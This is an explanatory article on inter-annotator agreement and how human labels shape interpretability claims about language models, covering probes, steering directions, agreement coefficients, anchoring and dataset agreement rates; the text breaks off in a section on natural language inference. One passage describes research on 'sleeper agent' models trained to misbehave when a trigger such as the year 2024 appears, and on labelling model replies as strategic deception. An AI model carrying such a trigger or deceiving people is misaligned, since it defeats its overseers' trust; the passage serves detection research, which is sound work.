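# Inter-annotator agreement and the claims interpretability research can make

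## Where human labels enter an interpretability claim

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same labels to the same items. An annotator is a person, or a language model used in place of one, and an item is anything to be labeled, such as a word, a sentence or a model's reply. Linguists and psychologists have long measured agreement to check their data. Interpretability research, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network, often depends on labeled data too. A researcher who reports that part of a language model represents sentiment, toxicity or deception has usually compared that part's activity with a set of labels, and people often disagree about such labels.

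Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier to sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic, using only a language model's internal state as the model processes each comment. On comments not used in training, the classifier matches the dataset's label 88% of the time. Two annotators who separately labelled the same comments agree on 80% of them. How much the 88% shows about the model depends on where the labels came from and what the researcher claims.

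### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any intermediate point are the model's activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's numbers separately. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers and keeps 1,024 numbers per token.

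A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. A label's decodability is how well a probe predicts it on items outside the probe's training set. The 88% in the example measures decodability. Probing needs a rule that assigns each input its value of the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule a labelling function and warns that obtaining one may take a lot of human work.

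A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. The weights of a linear probe give one direction. Researchers can also find a direction without a classifier, by averaging the activations over examples that have some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers found a "refusal" direction this way, by contrasting prompts that a model refuses with matched prompts that it answers. Moving the activations along that direction can strongly change how often the model refuses.

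Ablation and activation patching both alter a model's internal computation while it runs. In ablation, the researcher disables a component, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and checks whether the behaviour degrades. In patching, the researcher swaps in activations from a different input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one, and measures how much the output changes.

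These interventions are the main tools for finding circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a behaviour. In one well-studied circuit, an early attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses that information to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C A B, the model predicts C.

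Components such as single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that divides up the activations differently. It approximates the activations *h* as a sum *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of strengths, nearly all zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of it.

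### Four points of entry

Researchers use labels twice with a probe, first to train it and then to score it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a toxicity probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium with 561,808 comments from the Jigsaw dataset, each marked toxic or non-toxic. The probe scored 94% on a tenth of the comments, which they had held back. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), probes on four models scored between 91.0% and 96.1% on Jigsaw comments, so the imaginary 88% is a little low. Because the training and test comments come from the same pool, a probe that learns a labelling habit found throughout the pool scores higher for it. For example, if the annotators tended to mark every comment with a swear word as toxic, a probe that detects swearing would get credit for detecting toxicity.

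Some studies label a probe's data with a classifier trained on human annotations. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a model to write replies to toxic prompts, scored each reply with an existing toxicity classifier, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Replies scoring 0.49 and 0.51 would therefore get opposite labels, though human readers might see no difference between them.

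Researchers can also use probe scores to compare models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports higher average probe accuracy for a model whose training data included 25% from the forum 4chan than for a model trained without it (p = 0.0002), and concludes that the first has the better linear representation of toxicity. Comparing two models on the same labels is safer than quoting one score, since random label errors should lower both scores. It helps less if the labels tend to mark crude language as toxic, because the 4chan data contains a lot of it.

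The second place human labels enter is the choice of contrasting examples. To build a toxicity direction by subtraction, someone must sort comments into toxic and non-toxic groups, and any other difference between the groups ends up in the direction too. A researcher who keeps only the clear cases avoids most arguments about the sorting, but the direction is then built without the comments people disagree about.

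The third place human labels enter is grading. Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from the activations of GPT-2 medium while it continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The continuations' average toxicity, as scored by the automated rater Perspective API, fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the comment dataset, also developed Perspective, so the labels used to find the direction and the scores used to measure its effect probably share some assumptions about what toxicity is.

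The last step is naming the vectors that the probe helps find. Lee and colleagues searched the feed-forward blocks for the weight vectors most similar to the probe's direction, kept 128, and examined the words each one makes more likely. Several lists consist of obscenities, but one contains "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense", and another includes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Lee and colleagues call all of these vectors toxic, although many readers would call a comment containing "hypocritical" harsh but not toxic.

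Naming a sparse autoencoder feature leaves similar room for judgement. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert compared two features, one active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other active only on "state". Each automatic description fitted its feature, and only the comparison showed how arbitrary the boundary between them was. Two readers given the same twenty examples might also name a feature differently. If it responds to abusive comments, one might call it "toxicity" and the other "profanity".

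### Three sources of labels

Some labels need no annotator because the researcher fixes them when constructing the examples. In sentences generated from the template "The [noun] near the cabinets …", the chosen noun determines whether the verb should be singular or plural. Many circuit studies use labels of this kind. A standard example is indirect object identification, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define, and they consider this a weakness because it makes circuit discovery look easier than it is for an arbitrary task.

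Annotator disagreement does not affect all interpretability research equally. No one disputes the answers in a templated task such as identifying indirect objects, so low agreement among annotators of toxicity or sentiment is no objection to a circuit found with that task. But templates achieve this agreement by excluding disputed cases. English speakers differ over "the committee is" and "the committee are", so a template author leaves such nouns out. The evidence for the resulting circuit covers only the sentences in the template, and whether the circuit handles grammatical number in general is a further question.

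Toxicity and sentiment labels come from human judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a compact way to state the difficulty. Write the label that annotator *i* believes correct for item *j* as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is a truth common to everyone and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own departure from it. If every $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, disagreement comes from slips and hard items, and asking more people brings the majority closer to the truth. If the departures are real, because annotators hold different views of what makes a comment toxic, then a larger panel only gives a better estimate of the most common view. Most datasets store a gold label, a single label that counts as correct and is often a majority vote, and from the gold label alone nobody can tell the two cases apart.

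A third kind of label is an inference about the model itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To apply that label, an annotator needs to know the model's beliefs and goals, and its reply shows neither directly. They identify three ways the labelling can go wrong. The behaviour may be a trained reflex rather than a strategy, like that of a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. The model may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt asked for one. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

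One deception experiment mixes a constructed label with an inferred one. Researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024. A simple linear detector then separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, according to Barez and colleagues. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) The presence of the trigger is fixed by construction, so that label is not open to dispute. Saying that a model is deceiving someone when it responds to the trigger is an inference, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it is safe. Annotator agreement, high or low, is a poor guide to whether the inference is correct, because two annotators could agree on every reply and both be mistaken about the model.

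### Three meanings of "computes"

"This layer computes toxicity" can stand for at least three claims, and they lean on labels to different degrees.

The weakest claim is that the label can be decoded from the layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations predict whether a model will refuse, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. On that evidence alone, they can't say that the layer represents or computes refusal, because later layers may not use the information. A decodability claim depends entirely on the labels, since with different annotators the researcher would have trained a different probe and scored it against different answers.

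A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Harding, under which activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform its task. Researchers test for use with ablation and patching, though what these methods can show depends on the kind of causal claim. The role of human labels in these tests varies by study. A researcher can patch a plural subject into a singular sentence and measure the change in the probability of "are" without relying on human opinion at any stage. In the toxicity case, the researcher may rely on annotators twice, first for the labels that produced the direction being removed and then for ratings of whether the output improved.

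The third claim is that the information is toxicity itself, the construct in the name, and not something that tends to accompany it. High accuracy cannot establish this, and Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument for why. Klein states it for any pair of variables like the following. Let *T* be 1 for toxic comments and 0 for the rest, and let *N* be 1 for comments that contain swearing and 0 for the rest. Compare a score equal to *T* with a score equal to *T* + 0.5*N*. The second score is 1 or 1.5 for toxic comments and 0 or 0.5 for the others, so both scores rank every toxic comment above every non-toxic one and have a perfect AUROC. But adding a swear word to a comment that had none raises the second score, even if nothing else changes.

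Klein found the same thing in practice. When the training reviews mostly paired good food with good service, nearly equally accurate probes for restaurant service quality reacted very differently to edits that changed only the food remarks. In one model, those edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data no longer linked food to service. Klein measured what the scores track in the text, so it remains open whether the model uses any of it.

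The last of the three claims has the strictest requirements for the labels, which must be consistent and also measure the right concept. If the annotators treated swearing as toxic, a probe could match their labels perfectly and its score would still partly reflect swearing.

In the opening example, the 88% is the probe's agreement with the gold label, while the 80% is one person's agreement with another. A probe can match a majority vote more often than two individuals match each other, because a vote evens out some individual quirks. Some of the 80% is also agreement by chance, which coefficients such as kappa and alpha correct for. How to interpret the 88% depends mostly on why the annotators disagreed on the other 20% of comments. If they made random mistakes, those mistakes lower the measured accuracy, and the probe may track toxicity better than 88% suggests. But if one annotator counts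 swearing between friends as toxic and the other does not, they have no single definition of toxicity, and the 88% measures how well the probe reproduces whichever definition won the vote.

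## How to measure agreement between annotators

The 80% in the opening example is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators labeled the same way. Kappa and alpha correct it for agreement expected by chance, but only if the annotators worked separately.

### Collecting labels to compare

In many projects, each item is labelled by one annotator, except for a small subset that several annotators label. The researcher uses this subset to estimate how reliable the other labels are. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) summarises the rules for such a subset set by Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha. At least three annotators should label it, following written instructions fixed in advance and without consulting each other. If they discuss the hard items or settle them by vote, the labels record the group's decisions, and nobody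 can tell how often the annotators would have agreed on their own.

Annotators can discuss their disagreements after labelling, as long as the researcher keeps the original labels. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) calculated agreement from the labels their annotators submitted before a review in which a language model flagged possible errors.

Long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, which is a problem when an interpretability team labels its own data. Artstein and Poesio accept expert annotators where a task needs them, but the agreement then holds only for people with similar training.

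The subset also has to contain enough of each label. Krippendorff's rule is that every category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two annotators each call 5% of comments toxic, we would expect both to call the same comment toxic by chance 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The rule therefore requires 2,000 comments, which is more than most shared subsets contain.

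### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement, written $P_o$, depends on how many labels there are and how evenly annotators use them. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. If each independently labels a random 5% of comments toxic, they agree on 90.5% of comments.

Cohen's kappa, for two annotators who label the same items, compares $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

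$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. $P_e$ is the product of the two annotators' shares for each label, summed over all labels.

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 comments and agree on 900 of them:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 60 | 50 | 110 |
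| A: not toxic | 50 | 840 | 890 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Each annotator calls 11% of the comments toxic, so $P_e$ = 0.11² + 0.89² ≈ 0.804, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49. If they still agreed on 900 comments, but labeled 450 of those toxic and 450 non-toxic, with the disagreements again split evenly, each annotator would use each label half the time, so $P_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

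The gap between 0.49 and 0.80 comes from the toxic comments. In the first dataset, B confirms only 60 of the 110 comments that A calls toxic, or 55%. In the balanced dataset, B confirms 450 of 500, or 90%. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to this confirmation rate for the rare label. Kappa can be low even when percentage agreement is high, which some researchers call a paradox. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, since annotators who apply the common label indiscriminately will also agree on most items.

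If a researcher selects comments for the shared subset so that toxic ones are more common there than in the full pool, kappa will usually rise even if the annotators judge exactly as before. The value therefore describes only the subset.

### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators say "toxic" and the third says "not toxic", one pair in three agrees. The average of these shares over all items is $P_o$. For $P_e$, the researcher pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share of the pool and adds up the squares.

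Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi calculates expected agreement from the annotators' pooled label frequencies, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own. If A calls far more comments toxic than B does, expected agreement is lower under Cohen's method, so kappa is slightly higher than pi. The two values are usually close. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled frequencies for judging an annotation procedure, because the next project will use different annotators.

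Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between pairs of labels given to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between pairs drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. An item that only two of five annotators labelled still contributes one pair, so alpha can be computed even when some labels are missing. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. For unordered labels, all mismatches count equally. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 can count for more than one between 4 and 5.

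Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators label 100 utterances as statements, requests for information or checks. They agree on 88. Six of the mismatches are between statement and request, and the other six are between request and check. If every mismatch counts as 1, alpha is about 0.80. If a check counts as halfway between a statement and a request, $D_o$ is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/100 = 0.09, $D_e$ is 0.488, and alpha is 0.82. Researchers who report alpha should therefore state which distances they used.

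*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha for both of these reasons. Annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, and not every annotator rated every pair. Alpha for ordered scales was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Two annotators' ratings were within a point of each other 84% of the time for form and 82% for meaning, but ratings on a five-point scale can easily be that close by chance, and these percentages don't correct for it.

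| Coefficient | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales | Basis of the chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Skips them | No | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in a weighted version | Each annotator's own label frequencies |
| Fleiss's kappa | Usually three or more | No, every item needs the same number | No | Pooled label frequencies |
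| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | Pooled label frequencies |

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) is a longer guide of this kind that also covers highlighted passages and continuous scores. It mistakenly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and unordered labels, when alpha in that case is nearly identical to Scott's pi.

### Confidence intervals

An agreement coefficient calculated on a shared subset is an estimate and needs a confidence interval, usually obtained by bootstrapping. The researcher draws items at random from the subset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the coefficient. Each draw takes an item with all of its labels, because the coefficient compares labels on the same item. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

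For two annotators and a large sample, a formula can also give the confidence interval for kappa. In the example where each annotator labels 110 comments toxic, kappa is 0.49 and the 95% interval is about 0.40 to 0.58. With only 100 comments in total, in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.22 to 0.76, which is too wide to be of much use.

These intervals account only for variation in which items were sampled for the subset. With two or three annotators, a different set of people might produce a value well outside the interval. Testing whether kappa is above zero adds little, because annotators who take the task seriously almost always agree more often than chance predicts.

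### A rare label in practice, and Gwet's AC1

Thellmann and colleagues asked three professional annotators to label each of 100 Danish exam questions as "culturally sensitive", which roughly means that it calls for local or cultural knowledge, or "culturally agnostic". All three annotators agreed on 84 questions, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Yet Fleiss's kappa was 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.51.

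The cause is that 277 of the 300 labels were "sensitive". Chance agreement is therefore 0.923² + 0.077² ≈ 0.858, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. The evidence is also thin. In the published totals, 18 questions received at least one "agnostic" label, but only two received it from all three annotators. The Estonian questions had a more even mix of labels. Their unanimity was only slightly higher, at 91%, but their kappa was 0.83.

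Thellmann and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the Danish questions. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for $K$ labels, where $\pi_k$ is the overall share of label $k$:

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

With two labels, AC1's chance agreement is highest, at 0.5, when annotators use both equally, and it falls towards 0 as one label dominates. Kappa's chance agreement rises towards 1 instead. For the Danish questions, chance agreement is 0.14 under AC1 and 0.86 under kappa.

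AC1 assumes that annotators guess on only some items, and that when they guess, they pick every label equally often. If nearly all the labels are the same, the formula therefore gives a low estimate of guessing. That estimate is plausible for careful annotators with an easy task, but too low for annotators who choose the common label whenever they are unsure. For the two people who each call a random 5% of comments toxic, AC1 is about 0.90, even though their labels are unrelated and kappa is 0.

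In the worked example, AC1 is 0.88 for the dataset where B confirms 55% of A's toxic labels, but only 0.80 for the one where B confirms 90%. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how consistently annotators label a typical item. But an interpretability claim about toxicity depends on whether annotators can recognise toxic comments in particular, so kappa and the confirmation rate are more informative for it.

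Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 also need separate scales for interpretation. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for two raters diagnosing personality disorders, and uses the same scale to label the kappa "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial". According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, that scale was made for kappa and should not be applied to AC1.

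### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Many language-technology papers treat 0.8 as good agreement and 0.67 as the minimum. Artstein and Poesio trace both numbers to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, which reached the field through a 1996 article by Jean Carletta. Carletta reported that content analysts took values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had offered the lower number very cautiously, and by 2004 was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

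Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The kappa of 0.49 in the worked example is moderate on their scale but unusable on Krippendorff's.

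Labels can pass an agreement threshold and still be unsuitable for a given use. Annotators who all treat swearing as toxic could reach 0.95 while labelling swearing rather than toxicity. A single value can also hide disagreement about one category. Annotators who sort comments into harmless, insulting and threatening may agree well overall but rarely agree on threats, which is a serious problem for anyone training a probe to detect threats.

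A coefficient below a threshold doesn't necessarily mean the labels are unreliable. James points out that coefficients for single annotators often understate the stability of combined labels such as majority votes. Artstein and Poesio found that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality in their own projects. But they also mention useful collections of annotated text with values around 0.7, and they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose. They ask researchers to publish the full table of annotators' choices so that readers can check the labels they care about.

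### Self-agreement

Self-agreement is how often an annotator gives the same label when labelling the same item again. Researchers rarely measure it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched a database of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. They then had 16 annotators label 200 items from four tasks twice, two weeks apart. The annotators repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time, while pairs of different annotators matched 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of these items, so self-agreement on ordinary items is probably higher. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals labelling inconsistently.

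Self-agreement is calculated by treating an annotator's two rounds of labels as if they came from two annotators. If items are repeated too soon, annotators may remember their earlier answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the gap between rounds grew, one with gaps from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. A self-agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the interval, but more than a quarter of the 56 papers gave too little information to work it out.

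Making the repeats hard to spot also helps. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) gave annotators a batch of 100 new texts mixed with 50 they had already labelled. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* showed each repeated pair of responses after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order.

Measuring agreement on rare labels requires many repeated items. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) repeated 30 video clips with 90 descriptions, which annotators checked for 24 kinds of error. Many kinds appeared too rarely to estimate agreement. Among the more frequent errors in Italian, kappa between the two rounds ranged from 0.19 for a missing name to 0.66 for English wording.

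High self-agreement shows only that an annotator is consistent. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave recurring words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time, even weeks or months apart. A second person might have applied the scheme differently. The documents also repeat stock phrases, which are the easiest to label consistently. And because the annotator worked by correcting a parser, a program that analyses grammar, the parser may have suggested the same label both times.

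### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgements towards a value they have already seen. It matters whenever annotators check a machine's labels instead of labelling from scratch, because they all see the same suggestions. Suppose two annotators would agree with each other, and with the machine, on 80% of items. If each accepts the machine's label without thought on an independently chosen random half of the items, both accept it on a quarter of them and automatically agree there. Their agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85%, even though their own judgement has not improved.

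Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how much correcting a parser's output biases the resulting labels towards that parser. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student marked the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser. Both parsers scored about 82% against the labels made from scratch, but 89% and 88% against the corrected versions of their own output. Each parser also scored two or three points higher against corrections of the other's output than against the labels made from scratch, presumably because the two parsers make some of the same mistakes. Another student, who did not know where the labels came from, tended to prefer those made from scratch.

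Anchored labels are not always worse. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) also found that annotators agreed more when they corrected a parser's output, but it found no loss of quality, and working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos agreed more with AI suggestions than without them, scoring 0.67 against 0.62 on an index of how similar two sets of labels are. The study concludes that the suggestions did not distort their judgement, because the labels matched the consensus equally well with or without them. But the consensus combined the labels of all six annotators of each video, so the suggestions probably influenced it too.

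The risk is greater when the labels are a matter of opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions largely adopted them, which changed how often each theme appeared. They were no faster, but most groups with suggestions felt more confident. Scoring the language model against labels made with its help significantly raised its measured performance.

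To check for anchoring, a researcher can have some annotators label the shared subset without suggestions and compare agreement across the groups. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* did this with expert annotators. Pairs in which only one annotator saw suggestions agreed as well as pairs in which neither did, so the suggestions had not noticeably changed which labels people chose in that project.

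## Agreement rates for linguistic, sentiment and emotion labels

Annotators agree closely about parts of speech, less about sentiment and hardly at all about some emotions. The table below lists datasets roughly from highest to lowest agreement. The last column names an interpretability study that used the dataset, but only the discourse datasets have an entry. Miao and Kan (2025) used them in *Discursive Circuits* to look for the parts of GPT-2 medium that handle relations such as cause and contrast.

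| Label | Dataset | Annotators | Measure | Value | Interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Newswire, 300 sentences | 2 trained students per sentence | Percentage agreement | 94.8% | – |
| Syntactic dependencies | The same sentences | 2 trained students per sentence | Percentage agreement | 88.3% | – |
| Discourse relations | PDTB | Trained annotators | Percentage agreement | 84% | Miao and Kan |
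| Discourse relations | GDTB | Trained annotators | Kappa | 0.77 to 0.83 | Miao and Kan |
| Natural language inference | ChaosNLI, disputed items only | 100 crowd workers per item | Items whose majority label changed | 25% to 32% | – |
| Sentiment | Tweets, 8 language sets | 2 per tweet | Alpha, ordered scale | 0.12 to 0.61 | – |
| Implicit discourse relations | DiscoGeM | 10 crowd workers per item | Agreement rate | 0.40 | – |
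| 27 emotions | GoEmotions | 3 or 5 per comment | Cohen's kappa for each emotion | 0.10 to 0.75 | – |
| Emotion in dialogue | MELD, DailyDialog, IEMOCAP, EmoryNLP | 4, plus the original label | Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.14 to 0.43 | – |

Most of these figures date from before 2025, but researchers still use the datasets. Miao and Kan built their circuit study partly on the PDTB, whose text comes from 1989 newspaper articles. A 2026 study of language models as annotators relied on GoEmotions, which dates from 2020.

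### Why different coefficients give different rankings

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) reports four agreement measures calculated from the same pairs of labels. Two annotators gave the same label to 74.9% of tweets about Dow Jones companies and 67.5% of English tweets, but alpha is lower for the stock tweets, at 0.44 against 0.61. About 68% of the labels on stock tweets are "neutral", against 46% for the English set, so more of the matches would be expected by chance. If only a clash between positive and negative counts as disagreement, agreement is above 96% for both sets.

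Even within one dataset, which labels look reliable can depend on the measure of agreement. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) reports kappa for each of 27 emotions, along with the correlation between each annotator's choices and the average of the others'. The two measures are closely related across the emotions (r = 0.85), but "approval" ranks sixth by correlation and 21st by kappa.

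Agreement rates also depend on the choice of items and the unit counted. The ChaosNLI figure comes from items chosen because people had disagreed about them. The part-of-speech figure counts words, and agreement on whole sentences would be lower. If disagreements fell independently on 5.2% of words, only about a third of 20-word sentences would be free of them.

James cites a survey of 591 language datasets that found many papers report kappa without considering how unevenly annotators used the labels, how large the sample was or how expert the annotators were. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but some of the large ones are reliable. For example, if chance agreement on parts of speech were as high as 10%, kappa would still be 0.94, well above the best sentiment value.

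### Parts of speech, syntax and acceptability

The newswire figures come from Berzak and colleagues, whose anchoring experiment used different text. In dependency annotation, the annotator marks which word each word depends on and names the relation between them, such as subject or object. Two students annotated each sentence from scratch. They agreed on the link for 93.1% of words, on the relation name for 92.3%, and on both for 88.3%.

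Two more students then each reviewed one of the versions without seeing the other. Agreement rose to 95.7% for parts of speech and 90.3% for dependencies, so the review removed about a sixth of the disagreements in each task, presumably slips. The rest remained after review by students with two months of training and several more months of practice, though better guidelines might have settled some of them.

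Berzak and colleagues also cite a 1993 experiment from the Penn Treebank, the collection of annotated text that includes this newswire. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they tagged from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected an automatic tagger. Correcting the tagger halved the disagreement, but anchoring probably accounts for some of the improvement. Reported agreement rates for syntactic labels should therefore include the annotation method. Agreement also depends on expertise. In a French project, non-experts matched an expert's dependency labels only 79% of the time.

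A sentence is acceptable if it is possible in the language, even if it is false or makes no sense. There is little room for disagreement over templated pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains example sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled with the original author's judgement, so measuring agreement requires asking other speakers. A high probe score on CoLA shows that activations predict linguists' published judgements, some of which ordinary speakers may not share.

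### Discourse relations

A discourse relation is the link between two stretches of text. It can be explicit, marked by a connective such as "because", or implicit, in which case the annotator has to infer it. In the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), annotators infer implicit relations by deciding which connective would fit between the two stretches.

*GDTB* (Liu, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) applies the PDTB's scheme to 16 kinds of text, including conversations, court transcripts and vlogs. Kappa was 0.83 at the middle level of detail and 0.77 at the finest level, which also records direction, such as which part gives the reason for the other. Most of the labels began as automatic conversions from another scheme. If the annotators who produced these figures were correcting converted labels, anchoring may have raised their agreement. Liu and colleagues also quote 84% agreement for the PDTB itself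 and a kappa of 0.45 for crowd workers.

Implicit relations are much harder to annotate consistently. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, cite an estimate that two experts will disagree on about 44% of them. In one example, a writer says the planet has no room for two factions, then adds that one of them "must" give way. The second sentence could be an opinion about what should happen, if "must" means an obligation, or a statement of a result, if it means the outcome is inevitable. Yet fewer than 5% of PDTB items have an alternative label.

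The DiscoGeM dataset keeps the variation among its annotators' labels. Ten crowd workers chose a connective for each item, and each connective stood for one of 29 relation types. Items received an average of 6.3 different labels. Yung and colleagues give an agreement rate of 0.404, which is probably the share of workers who chose an item's most common label. The share of worker pairs who chose the same label must be far lower, given how many different labels each item received.

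Annotation guidelines also affect agreement. *How compatible are our discourse annotations?* (2017) compared the PDTB's labels with those of RST-DT, a corpus that represents each text as a tree of relations. The labels agreed poorly on implicit relations, and the paper attributes this mainly to the instructions. PDTB annotators looked for a connective that fit, which steered them towards specific relations. RST-DT annotators most often chose a general label for added information. When they chose a more specific label, the two corpora matched fairly well.

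This affects how to interpret Miao and Kan's circuits. They took annotated passages, kept the first part, changed the connective and had GPT-4o-mini write a continuation to fit. GPT-2 medium then had to choose between the continuations. It should complete "Bob is hungry, so" with him going to the canteen, and "Bob is hungry, but" with the canteen being closed. Because the prompt includes the connective, people who disagree about an implicit relation could still agree on the answer. One author checked 40 examples and found them all valid, but an agreement rate would require at least two checkers.

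Circuits found with PDTB examples also worked on examples from other annotation schemes, which Miao and Kan take as a sign that the model may have a shared representation of discourse relations. But they had first translated the other schemes' relations into PDTB relations and chosen the new connectives accordingly, so the result shows that the circuits transfer to new text under that translation. It is weaker evidence that the schemes describe the same thing, because annotators working under two schemes often do not choose matching relations for the same passage.

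### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, an annotator reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, five people label each development item, and the majority label becomes the gold label.

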